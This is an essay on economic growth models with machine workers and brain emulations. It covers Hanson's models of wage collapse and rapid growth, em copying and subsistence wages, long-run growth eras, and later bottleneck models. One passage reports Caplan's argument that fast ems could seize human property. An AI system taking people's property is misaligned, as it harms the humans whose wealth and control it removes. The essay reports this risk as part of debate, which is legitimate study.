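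## A growth model with machine workers

The simplest model in Hanson's 2001 growth paper applies whether emulations or ordinary AI come first. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced an early version as an analysis of "uploads or AIs". The model requires only that machines can do any job a person can do and that they keep getting cheaper. It ignores the differences between jobs that slow automation in the border-job model, which makes the effects of machine workers on wages and growth easier to see.

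### The ingredients

Output in the model is:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output per year, L is labour, and M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them. K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's education. A is the general level of technology. When A rises by 1 percent, the same inputs produce 1 percent more.

The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each input contributes. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, so 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. If each input earns its marginal product, labour then receives 25 percent of output. That is far below the official labour share, partly because Hanson counts the return on education and training as income from capital.

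The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling labour and every kind of capital raises output by 71 percent. One possible reason is that the amount of land is fixed. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) includes land in a similar model, where landowners receive the rest of the output. Without some limit of this kind, growth in the model would keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

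Labour is the number of people, H, plus the number of machine workers, U. Adding them implies that one machine worker can replace one person in any job, which economists call perfect substitution. A machine worker and a unit of ordinary computer capital have the same price, P.

All growth rates in Hanson's model compound continuously, and he fixes three of them in advance. Population grows 1.5 percent a year, technology improves 1 percent a year, and computer prices fall 34.7 percent a year, halving every two years. New capital is ready for use at once and never wears out. Investors demand a constant interest rate as long as output grows steadily.

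### When a machine worker is worth buying

As in the border-job model, owning a computer costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses:

yearly cost of a computer = (interest rate + rate of price decline) × P

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a computer costs its owner 39.7 percent of its price each year. A machine that can replace a person earning $60,000 a year is therefore worth buying once its price falls to about $151,000. If computer prices were stable, investors would pay up to $1.2 million for the same machine. Rapid price declines thus make investors wait for a much lower price.

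While machine workers cost too much, nobody builds them, and all labour is human. The wage is then:

wage = α × Y / H

Wages rise in step with output per person, as they have for most of modern history. Ordinary computers contribute to this by making everyone more productive.

Once machine workers cost less per year than people, firms start buying them. Each additional one lowers the marginal product of labour, and firms keep buying until it equals the yearly cost of a machine. This is arbitrage: as long as one kind of worker is cheaper than another that does the same job, employers can profit by switching. People now earn what machines cost:

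wage = (interest rate + rate of price decline) × P

With a constant interest rate, the wage falls as fast as the price of computers. A $60,000 wage drops to $30,000 in two years and to less than $2,000 in ten. Interest rates would probably rise during the switch to faster growth, which could hold wages up for a while. But rates would have to keep rising very quickly to prevent the fall.

Cheap machines can lower wages even when employers replace no one, because they limit what an employer will pay the workers who stay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the same result in a newer model, where the wages of replaceable workers fall as AI gets cheaper, regardless of how many lose their jobs.

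### From 4.3 percent growth to 45 percent

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology plus the sum of each input's growth rate times its exponent. The next step is to work out how fast each input grows.

Investors add ordinary capital until its marginal product, β × Y / K, equals the interest rate. Since that rate is constant, K has to grow as fast as output. They add computers until the marginal product of a computer equals its yearly cost, which falls 34.7 percent a year. The number of computers therefore grows at g + 0.347.

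Before machine workers pay, labour grows only as fast as the population:

g = 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 0.347)

Moving the terms with g to the left gives 0.48 × g = 0.0207, so output grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Wages rise 2.8 percent a year, the difference between output growth and population growth.

After machine workers pay, labour grows at the same rate as the number of computers:

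g = 0.01 + 0.25 × (g + 0.347) + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 0.347)

This gives 0.23 × g = 0.1036, so output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 45 percent a year. Output is 57 percent higher after one year and doubles in about 18 months.

Growth is about ten times as fast as before. A factor of five arises because labour now gets cheaper as quickly as computers do. The remaining factor of two comes from reinvestment, because the economy can now use extra output to make more workers as well as more equipment for them.

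Hanson thought such fast growth was less far-fetched than it sounds. In his 1998 history of world growth, his median forecast was that output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that this forecast was very uncertain, and 2025 passed without any such change.

### How much depends on computer prices

The assumption about computer prices matters most. The table keeps Hanson's other numbers and varies only the rate at which computers get cheaper.

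| Computer prices | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 34 months |
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Halve every 1.7 years | 4.6% | 52% | 16 months |

If computers did not get cheaper, machine workers would raise the growth rate by only about half, to a level that fast-growing countries already reach. Falling computer prices account for about 41 percentage points of the 45 percent growth rate in Hanson's example.

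The last row matches the recent trend for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Doubling times from 1.4 to 2.3 years would also fit the data. Performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Hanson's assumption that prices halve every two years therefore still looks reasonable for chips. But a machine worker also needs a server, a building and electricity, and for physical work it needs a body. If these make up half of its cost and never get cheaper, the machine worker would still cost 52 percent of its original price after ten years, instead of the 3 percent implied by chip prices alone. Wages would then fall by about half and level off.

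Chip rents have recently risen, contrary to Epoch AI's trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) puts the hourly cloud rent at $3.28 in September, up 22 percent in a month. Old chips normally lose value when better ones come out, but there were too few new ones to meet demand.

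In the model, people's wages follow the yearly cost of a machine worker, so a shortage of chips would keep wages higher. But a machine worker could get cheaper even while chip rents rose, if better software let it do the same job with fewer chips.

### Jobs reserved for people

Some customers may pay extra to have a human serve them, perhaps for the status. Hanson considers a version in which jobs that only people can do keep earning 5 percent of output. Growth after the switch is then 31 percent a year instead of 45, and output doubles in 27 months instead of 18.

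The effect on wages is much larger. Once everyone works in the reserved jobs, people share 5 percent of a rapidly growing total, so wages rise almost as fast as output. Before that, wages would probably fall, because only a fifth of workers hold reserved jobs at the time of the switch and the others have to compete with machines until they can move. With Hanson's numbers, wages would drop by about half over two years and take roughly another two and a half to recover.

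Wages recover in this way only if displaced workers, such as accountants and lorry drivers, can do the jobs reserved for humans, and if customers keep spending the same share of their income on human service as they get richer. If that share shrank as fast as output per person grew, wages would not rise.

### Learning by doing

Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience. Each 1 percent increase in all the output ever produced raises A by φ percent, and each 1 percent increase in total past use of computers lowers their price by ψ percent. He sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, which reproduces the familiar doubling time of 16 years. The growth rate becomes:

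g = α × population growth / (1 − β − φ − γ / (1 − ψ))

Here α is the share of output that goes to human labour, and γ is the share that goes to computers, including machine workers. The denominator is initially 0.088. Moving one percentage point of output from human labour to computers lowers it by 0.091, to just below zero. The model then has no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit.

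A slightly smaller shift has almost as large an effect. If the share of human labour falls from 25 to 24.1 percent, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. If technology grows at a fixed rate, the same shift shortens the doubling time only to 14 years.

A model this sensitive is a poor guide to when growth would take off. With these values of φ and ψ, all technological progress comes from experience in production. If only half of it did, and the rest came from sources that do not depend on output, such as basic science, steady growth would disappear only when the share of human labour had fallen to about 6 percent. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Faster growth gives the economy more experience, which makes machines cheaper and speeds up growth again.

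### Who gets richer when wages collapse

In the main version of the model, human wages fall from 25 percent of output to about 0.5 percent within five years of the switch. Total output keeps growing, and the rest of the income goes to the owners of the machines, other capital and scarce resources such as land.

Consider a household that earns $60,000 a year from work and $10,000 from investments. If it keeps a constant fraction of all capital, its investment income grows as fast as output:

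| Years after the switch | Wages | Investment income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $24,600 | $54,600 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $60,600 | $75,600 |
| 10 | $1,900 | $903,000 | $905,000 |

The household has a few bad years and then becomes rich. It would have to reinvest a large part of this money to keep its share of a fast-growing capital stock. A household with no investments would have only the wages in the second column, while the economy grew about 90-fold in ten years.

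Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments. They wrote their essay, *Life after work*, for Mechanize, a company that works on automation.

Many people own too little for this to work. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house does not help produce computers, robots or energy, so its value may not grow with the economy. Small investors also cannot buy shares in many of the fastest-growing companies, which are private.

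Hanson's K includes education, and in the model all of K keeps earning a return after machines arrive. But a lawyer can earn a return on a law degree only by working, and a machine with the same skills would compete for that work. Training is the most valuable asset many professionals have, and they could lose the return on it along with the rest of their pay.

People in poor countries would be especially exposed. Their economies have been catching up by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell argues that if machines can do the same work, each country's relative income will depend roughly on how much capital it starts with. A country with many workers and few machines would then lose its main way of getting richer.

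Wages could even fall below what a person needs to live, because machine workers need no food or housing. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) gives this about a one in three chance of happening within 20 years and two in three within 100. He points out that people would not necessarily starve, since they could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

Barnett also answers the argument that comparative advantage will protect people. According to this principle, even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can gain by specialising in the tasks where the disadvantage is smallest and trading for the rest. He accepts that people would still have useful work, but argues that it might not pay enough to buy food.

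### How the assumptions bias the results

Perfect substitution alone is not enough to make wages collapse. Trammell argues that if a robot could do a day's human work on a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that electricity would be very valuable, so its price might rise instead of the wage falling. He finds that wages reliably fall if machine workers also crowd some limited resource. Wages can fall too if the machines that replace people improve faster than the equipment that helps them. Hanson's model has both features, because total returns diminish and computers get cheaper while ordinary capital does not.

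Other economists get different results by changing these features. In one version of Hanson's model, Trammell and Korinek let technology improve equipment but not robots, and wages merely stagnate. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs and that doubling both doubles output. The labour share still falls to zero, but total wages never drop below their level before the machines. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. Restrepo concedes that this argument fails if the zone must compete with the machines for land or other limited resources.

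Hanson describes his assumption of diminishing returns as cautious, and it does lower his estimate of growth. If he raises every exponent by 20 percent, while adjusting technology growth to keep the earlier growth rate about the same, the doubling time after the switch falls from 18 months to less than six months. But the assumption is pessimistic for wages. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation at present, because natural resources receive only a small share of income.

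Assuming perfect substitution also exaggerates both economic growth and the fall in wages if people remain better at some work. This matters a great deal if that work includes making the machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which robots can replace people at everything except building robots, and human labour keeps a positive share of income. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, the wages of the engineers and researchers who build AI rise faster than output.

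Hanson's model assumes instant production, which makes the switch too fast. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), and Hanson's economy would double its output in less time than that. The expansion of computing is more plausible, because the model needs the number of machine workers to grow about 2.2-fold a year, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

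Ordinary capital is a bigger obstacle, because in the model factories, roads and power stations must also increase by 57 percent a year. Barnett contrasts the world's computing power, which doubles every few years, with the American railway network, which would be extremely hard to double. Slow production of machine workers would protect wages, but wages could fall sooner if machine workers multiplied faster than the equipment they needed.

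The model ignores wear on machines. If machines lost a fifth of their usefulness each year, a machine worker would cost its owner about 60 percent of its price annually instead of 40 percent. The price would have to fall to about $101,000 before replacing someone on $60,000 was worthwhile, which would delay the switch by only a little over a year. The growth rates before and after the switch would stay the same, because constant wear raises the yearly cost of capital without changing how fast that cost falls.

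Hanson's model assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, which probably makes growth after the switch too slow, since machine workers could also do research. Faster progress would not help wages in the model, although Barnett thinks it might do so for many years. When general technology improves, all labour becomes more productive, so firms buy more machine workers until the wage falls back to the cost of a machine. Faster progress in computing makes machines cheaper and lowers wages sooner.

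## Population, wages and growth in an economy of emulations

Hanson's growth model treats machine workers as interchangeable units, manufactured like any other equipment. An emulation, or em, would also be a copy of a particular person, and copying an em would copy its training. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson works out how this would affect jobs, pay and growth if ems arrived while people still did most of the work.

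### One accountant, many copies

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy borrows the price of its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs, another copy pays for itself, so copying continues until lawyers' pay is close to the lowest wage that any such em will accept. This requires only a few willing ems, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high.

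Suppose hardware, energy and upkeep cost $3 for each hour an em runs, and it works 12 hours in every 24. Its subsistence wage, the pay that just covers these costs, is then $6 per working hour. Training it as an accountant costs $500,000, and each copy can work 50,000 hours before it retires.

| Copies | Training cost per hour worked | Total cost per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $16.00 |
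| 10 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 1,000 | $0.01 | $6.01 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.00001 | $6.00 |

Suppose also that a country has 100,000 human accountants who earn $30 an hour, and that each doubling of their number lowers their pay by 29 percent. Pay falls to $6 when there are 2.5 million accountants, 25 times as many as before. Customers then spend $15 million an hour on accounting, up from $3 million, but nearly all of it pays for hardware. The human accountants can accept $6 an hour or look for other work. Hanson expected the same for his lawyers, with the profession growing while many of its original members lose their positions.

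Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejects much of the book but accepts this part of the argument. On Econlib (2011), he summed up their agreement as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that growing populations tend to get richer, and Thomas Malthus argued that they stay poor because their numbers grow as fast as their output. Caplan expects wages to fall to subsistence for both people and machines, but people would also own land, capital and the machines.

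Half of the $6 pays for hours when the em is resting. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes how an employer could avoid most of that cost by saving a copy of a well-rested surgeon, running a duplicate until it tires, then deleting the duplicate and starting another from the saved copy. The employer then pays for hardware almost only while the em is working, so the subsistence wage drops toward $3. This works for tasks that need no memory of the day before. Hanson expects most ems to be copies made for a short task and ended when it is done.

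### Fewer than a thousand originals

In his 2016 essay, Hanson expects the number of ems to grow quickly toward trillions. If the number doubled every month, it would go from a million to a trillion in 20 months. He also expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand very capable and hard-working people. An employer who could hire any number of copies of the best accountant would have little reason to hire the second best. The first ems in each trade would also have more experience and a record that lenders could check.

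Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. He assumes that running costs are proportional to speed over a very wide range. At $3 per hour of its own experience, such an em would cost $3,000 per hour of real time but do a thousand hours of work in that hour, so the work would cost the same as at human speed. But the work would finish sooner, and a firm could speed up whichever part of a project was late. The largest brain model to date ran at least 65 times slower than a brain, so running it at a thousand times brain speed would need a machine about 65,000 times faster.

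In 1994 Hanson thought that very fast ems would not be worth their cost at first, because most of their colleagues would be people and most physical processes would run at human speed. He expected high speeds to become worthwhile once ems worked mainly with other ems.

He expects an em's career to last a century or two of its own time, until its mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger copies. At a thousand times human speed, a hundred-year career takes about five weeks. If the economy doubled every month, an em would see only one or two doublings over that career, about as many as a person sees in a 40-year career today. The economy could therefore seem fairly steady to ems, even if humans found it very unstable. Retirement would be cheap, because an em that slowed to a thousandth of human speed would cost about $26 a year to run.

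Alexander doubts that these workers would stay recognisably human. Employers could adjust an em's brain with the equivalent of a perfectly targeted stimulant, and he fears this would leave workers able to think only about the task in front of them. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that breaks make people more productive whether or not they are motivated, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Hanson's book estimates that people need about a tenth of the working day for breaks. A worker that needed no breaks would be only about 10 percent cheaper for the same output than the book assumes, a small saving compared with the fall from $30 to $6.

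Caplan makes a related objection in his Econlib review of Hanson's book. Hanson uses studies of people in general to predict how ems would behave, but he also expects employers to copy a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most docile workaholics they could find, which would make most of the book's detail wrong. Hanson challenged him to test this on five random pages. Caplan judged the book about 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from the same comments and attributed half of that to Caplan's picture of ems as literally robot-like.

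Hanson's main defence is that workers have varied widely before. From about 1820 to 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, yet historians find it useful to compare them with people today. Caplan is right that selection this severe has no precedent, since no economy has ever drawn its workers from only a thousand people. The lack of precedent weakens Hanson's predictions about clans, friendships and politics much more than his prediction about wages, which depends mainly on the price of hardware and how easily ems can be copied.

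Caplan (2016) also expects most ems to be slaves in effect, because most people, and therefore the law, would not regard them as human. Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias) that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either people would volunteer because they expected their ems to be treated well, or someone would have to kill them against their will. A slave would cost an employer only slightly less than a free em on a subsistence wage, because both need the same hardware. Alexander reports this as one of Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery. Slavery would matter more for copying, because only a free em could refuse to be copied.

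### How close to subsistence

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, asks whether ems would earn 50 percent more than subsistence or 1 percent more. He thinks Hanson hints at 50 percent and that summaries of the book will miss the difference. In the accounting example, an em would earn $9 an hour with the 50 percent premium and $6.06 with the 1 percent premium. An em earning $9 could save a third of its pay or work fewer hours.

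Wages would depend on who controls the number of copies. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the copies of one person might decide together how many more to make, much as a software company sets a price well above the cost of another download. In his later essay, he expects a few suppliers to dominate each labour market, which would make it easier to limit supply.

Competition between families of copies limits what such an agreement can achieve. If one family's accountants get 20 percent more done per hour than those of the next best family, and the rivals charge $6 an hour, the better accountants can charge up to $7.20. At $9, a 50 percent premium, they would lose their customers. Sustaining that premium would require either a large lead in skill or an agreement among several families, and each family could gain by breaking it. In a trade with many similar competitors, McCluskey's 1 percent is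 closer to the likely premium.

Refusing to be copied would help little unless nearly everyone refused. The ems willing to work for the least would get the loans and make the most copies, so their attitudes would soon be typical. Hanson expected investors to speed this up by looking for capable people who would value life even when it was hard.

A patent could hold wages up for longer. *Bryan Caplan on the economics of Star Trek replicators* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It) repeats an exam question in which researchers patent a perfect substitute for human labour that costs nothing to copy. Caplan's answer is that human wages fall while the patent lasts, but not to zero, because the patent's owner limits the number of copies to keep the price up. If a company with exclusive rights to em accountants charged $20 an hour for their work, human accountants could also earn $20. But most of the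 gain from restricting copies would go to the company, and human workers would lose this protection when the patent expired or a competitor got around it.

Governments could ban copying, license it or tax it. Hanson preferred a tax. If ems paid a $10 tax for each working hour, an em accountant would cost $16 an hour, people could earn up to $16 an hour for the same work, and the state could give the revenue to those who had lost their jobs. He noted that, counted per em, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He thought a ban would only delay ems, because some country would eventually allow them and others might make copies in secret. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the change would be more sudden when it came. Piracy is another danger, because someone who stole one copy of a trained em could run any number of copies without paying for the training.

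### What people would live on

Since few humans could compete with ems for wages, Hanson expects most people to live on investments in the em economy. He warns that those without assets, charity or government support could starve.

Hanson and Caplan disagree about how long humans would control this wealth. Hanson thinks humans' share would eventually become small, because they would invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of their income. Caplan thinks humans would own the ems and therefore everything else.

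Caplan thinks that if ems are as human as Hanson assumes, their speed is a danger to humans. If each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, Caplan puts the risk at about 40 percent per calendar year, which requires about a hundred generations in that year. At a thousand times human speed, a year holds about forty generations of 25 years each, which lowers the risk to 18 percent, still too high for humans to rely on their property for retirement. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says he meant to offer only a reasonable hope, and that he can say little about what happens after the year or two that the em era might last.

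### Two million years of growth

Hanson's book assumes that an em economy would double every month, growing roughly 4,000-fold in a year. His growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, or less than six months with more generous assumptions, so the one-month figure needs other support.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make as many machines as they contain, of similar quality and variety. He also cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. These figures indicate how fast machines can make machines when materials, buildings and power are already available, but a growing economy has to produce those as well.

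The rest of the support is historical. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long. Because there are no records of output for most of that time, De Long estimated it from population, using a simple relation between population growth and income per person.

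Hanson treats history as a series of economies that each grow at a steady rate, with a faster one eventually overtaking a slower one. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one, total output is:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. The change of pace is more abrupt when a is larger, and very gradual when a is close to 0. The best-fit value of a is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which suggests that farming replaced foraging. For the change to industry it is 0.094, which suggests that industry and the older economy helped each other grow.

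| Period of growth | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 |

The world economy would double every 6.3 years once the transition to industry was complete. Hanson's later work uses 15 years, which is closer to the growth people have experienced.

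In each new period in the table, the economy grew between 144 and 246 times as fast as in the one before. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson suggests that faster growth may be possible only once an economy is large or dense enough to support it, as farming was possible only once people had reliable sources of food. He also thinks that people in each new era found a faster way to spread innovations.

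Hanson's projection depends heavily on the doubling time he starts from. In a 2008 magazine article quoted by Econlib (2008), he predicted that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would then double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the 6.3-year figure instead gives nine days to five and a half weeks, which is close to his range.

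### Few eras and uncertain data

Three speed-ups are very few to generalise from, and one of them compares human output with the size of animal brains. Hanson concedes that brain size is not obviously a kind of output, and excluding that comparison leaves only two speed-ups. There is even less evidence for the foraging period. Before 10,000 BC, the series contains only two population estimates, of about 10,000 people at two million BC and half a million at around 750,000 BC.

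*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether a pattern like this can predict anything. It makes sense to correct a project plan using the record of similar projects, because planners are known to usually underestimate how long projects take. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that economic eras must keep speeding up by the same factor.

Growth may instead have accelerated continuously, without separate eras, as a larger population had more ideas and those ideas supported a still larger population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats both accounts as possible. David Roodman, who built a model of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, works from the continuous account. He points out that past slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, but he does not think anyone can be sure that the present one will.

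Hanson tested a simple model of continuous acceleration called a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date. Its average error was 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for his three-era model, partly because that model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Still, the best-fitting hyperbola is obviously flawed, because it became infinite in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson cites their work as a notorious warning against taking a fitted curve too literally.

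If growth accelerates smoothly, growth rates should rise for years before any explosion, but if a new era begins, the new economy can double many times while it is still too small to notice. In Hanson's illustration, growth in 2041 is only 6 percent above its usual rate, for example 3.2 percent instead of 3. Six years later, output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

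Hanson calls the pattern a weak clue, but one of the few concrete ones available. He adds that forecasts of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic to people living beforehand. That is a good reason not to dismiss the projection for sounding strange, though most forecasts that sound fantastic have turned out to be wrong.

### The forecast and the growth that followed

In 1998, Hanson's median forecast was that output would double every one to two years from around 2025, which would require growth of 41 to 100 percent a year. World output grew by about 3 percent in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly the same for 2026. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years.

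Hanson's other forecast dates have not yet passed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a faster era within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The dates in the revised paper of 2000 include 2032, 2066, 2072 and 2120, depending on the model and on what he assumes the eras have in common. Because the method produces such different dates, many of its forecasts could fail without refuting it, so those that have not yet failed give it little support.

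Hanson warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. When he used only data up to 1900, the three-era model still gave industry a doubling time of 6.4 years, but it put the date when industry would become the largest part of the economy at 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler model that added four growing economies together came much closer, predicting 35-fold growth.

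The three-era model, which Hanson preferred, fits growth since 2000 poorly. His fitted numbers imply that world growth should have risen from about 4 percent a year in 1960 to 5.8 percent in 2025, on the way to more than 11 percent. Instead it fell from about 5 percent in the 1960s to about 3 percent now. This is more damaging than the missed date, because the projected doubling time of one to two weeks starts from the 6.3-year doubling time that the world was supposed to be approaching. The version with four economies implies a steady 15-year doubling time, which is closer to actual growth but still too fast.

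This makes history a weaker reason to expect the economy to double every month, so more of the argument depends on how fast factories could multiply. None of it tests what would happen after someone built cheap ems.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, and lists possible obstacles: zoning, other regulation, shortages of natural resources and good locations, and essential tasks that ems do badly and slow humans have to finish. Hanson replies that the same argument would have applied to farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He also thinks a city or nation would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles to em growth if fast growth could let it dominate the world.

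In a further reply on Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that doubling the economy monthly requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because faster change runs into more of them. He gives such growth at most a one-in-a-million chance even if ems exist, and predicts that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

One in a million is hard to defend as the probability of a kind of event that has arguably happened twice. Caplan expects a few extra percentage points of growth, which is close to what Hanson's growth model gives if computers stop getting cheaper. In that case, machine workers raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. Anyone who expects so little has to believe either that hardware prices will stop falling or that other shortages will cancel out the benefit. But Caplan makes a good point about acceleration. Industry had two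 centuries to build railways, train engineers and change laws. An economy that doubled monthly would have to double its supply of electricity, copper and chip factories every month, and delays that hardly matter at 3 percent growth would stop it.

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's review, asked what the ems would produce and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Production of these goods, which are slow to build today, would therefore grow fastest.

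Hanson's argument would still hold if only one region sped up at first. A region that started with a thousandth of the world's output and doubled its output every month would match the rest of the world in ten months. But within months its orders for ore, turbines and chip-making machines would exceed everything that countries still growing at 3 percent a year could supply, and it would have to produce nearly all of those things itself.

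## Later growth models and what limits the speed

Caplan lists bottlenecks without estimating how much each would slow growth. In Hanson's 2001 model, machines can do any job and factories can make them immediately. Later economists have added limits that this model leaves out, one at a time, and calculated their effects. These limits are tasks that machines can't do, the pace of saving, the price of computing and scarce resources. Most of their models describe AI in general, but they apply equally well to an em that could do any job.

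### Tasks that hold back the rest

A bottleneck matters more when nothing else can replace it. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

Suppose a clinic reads scans and treats patients. Each task starts at 1 unit, and together they produce 1 unit of health care. AI then multiplies the number of scans the clinic can read, while the amount of treatment stays the same.

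| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the scans | Output with 1,000 times the scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, because patients still have to wait for treatment. If the staff who used to read scans retrain and treat patients, output can at most quadruple.

Spending also shifts toward the bottleneck. With ten times the scans and an elasticity of 0.5, treatment's share of spending rises from 50 to 91 percent, and treatment providers' pay more than triples. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth often take a rising share of spending.

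Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to a whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, their production function becomes:

output = A / ((1 − h)²/K + h²/L)

When capital is plentiful, the term h²/L limits output, where h is the fraction of tasks that only people can do and L is the number of workers. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, h² falls by 2 percent a year, so output can grow by 2 percent a year as long as investment keeps up. At this rate, an economy that started with no automation would have automated 63 percent of its tasks after one century and 95 percent after three centuries.

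In the paper's simulation of steady automation, workers still receive about two-thirds of income as the automated fraction approaches 100 percent, because the shrinking set of tasks they crowd into is essential and expensive. The paper cites computing as a cautionary example, because calculation speeds have risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War but economic growth has not accelerated.

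The same kind of equation can also produce very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask what happens if machine work becomes practically unlimited on every task except a fraction h, and everyone moves to the tasks that are left:

increase in output = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

With h at 10 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If that rise takes ten years, output grows 58 percent a year, but if it takes a century, output grows less than 5 percent a year. With bottlenecks of this strength, the growth rate therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to automate the other tasks.

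The result is very sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87. Automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 66-fold at the lowest value and nearly 50-million-fold at the highest, a figure too large to take literally. "Practically unlimited" is also a strong assumption, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers.

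### Automation against saving

Machines have to exist before they can do anyone's job, and someone has to save the money to build them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The level that machines can reach rises exponentially, and people keep their scarcity value as long as:

K/L > (1 − h)/h

In this model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. The condition means that there are more units of capital per automated task than workers per remaining human task. With 10 units of capital per worker, it holds until machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, people compete with machines for the same tasks, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

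Wages can start to fall before machines can do every task. In an example with 10 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. Anyone judging automation by wages before the peak would conclude that it was very good for workers.

If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, the outcome depends on whether automation or saving moves faster. With the paper's parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run.

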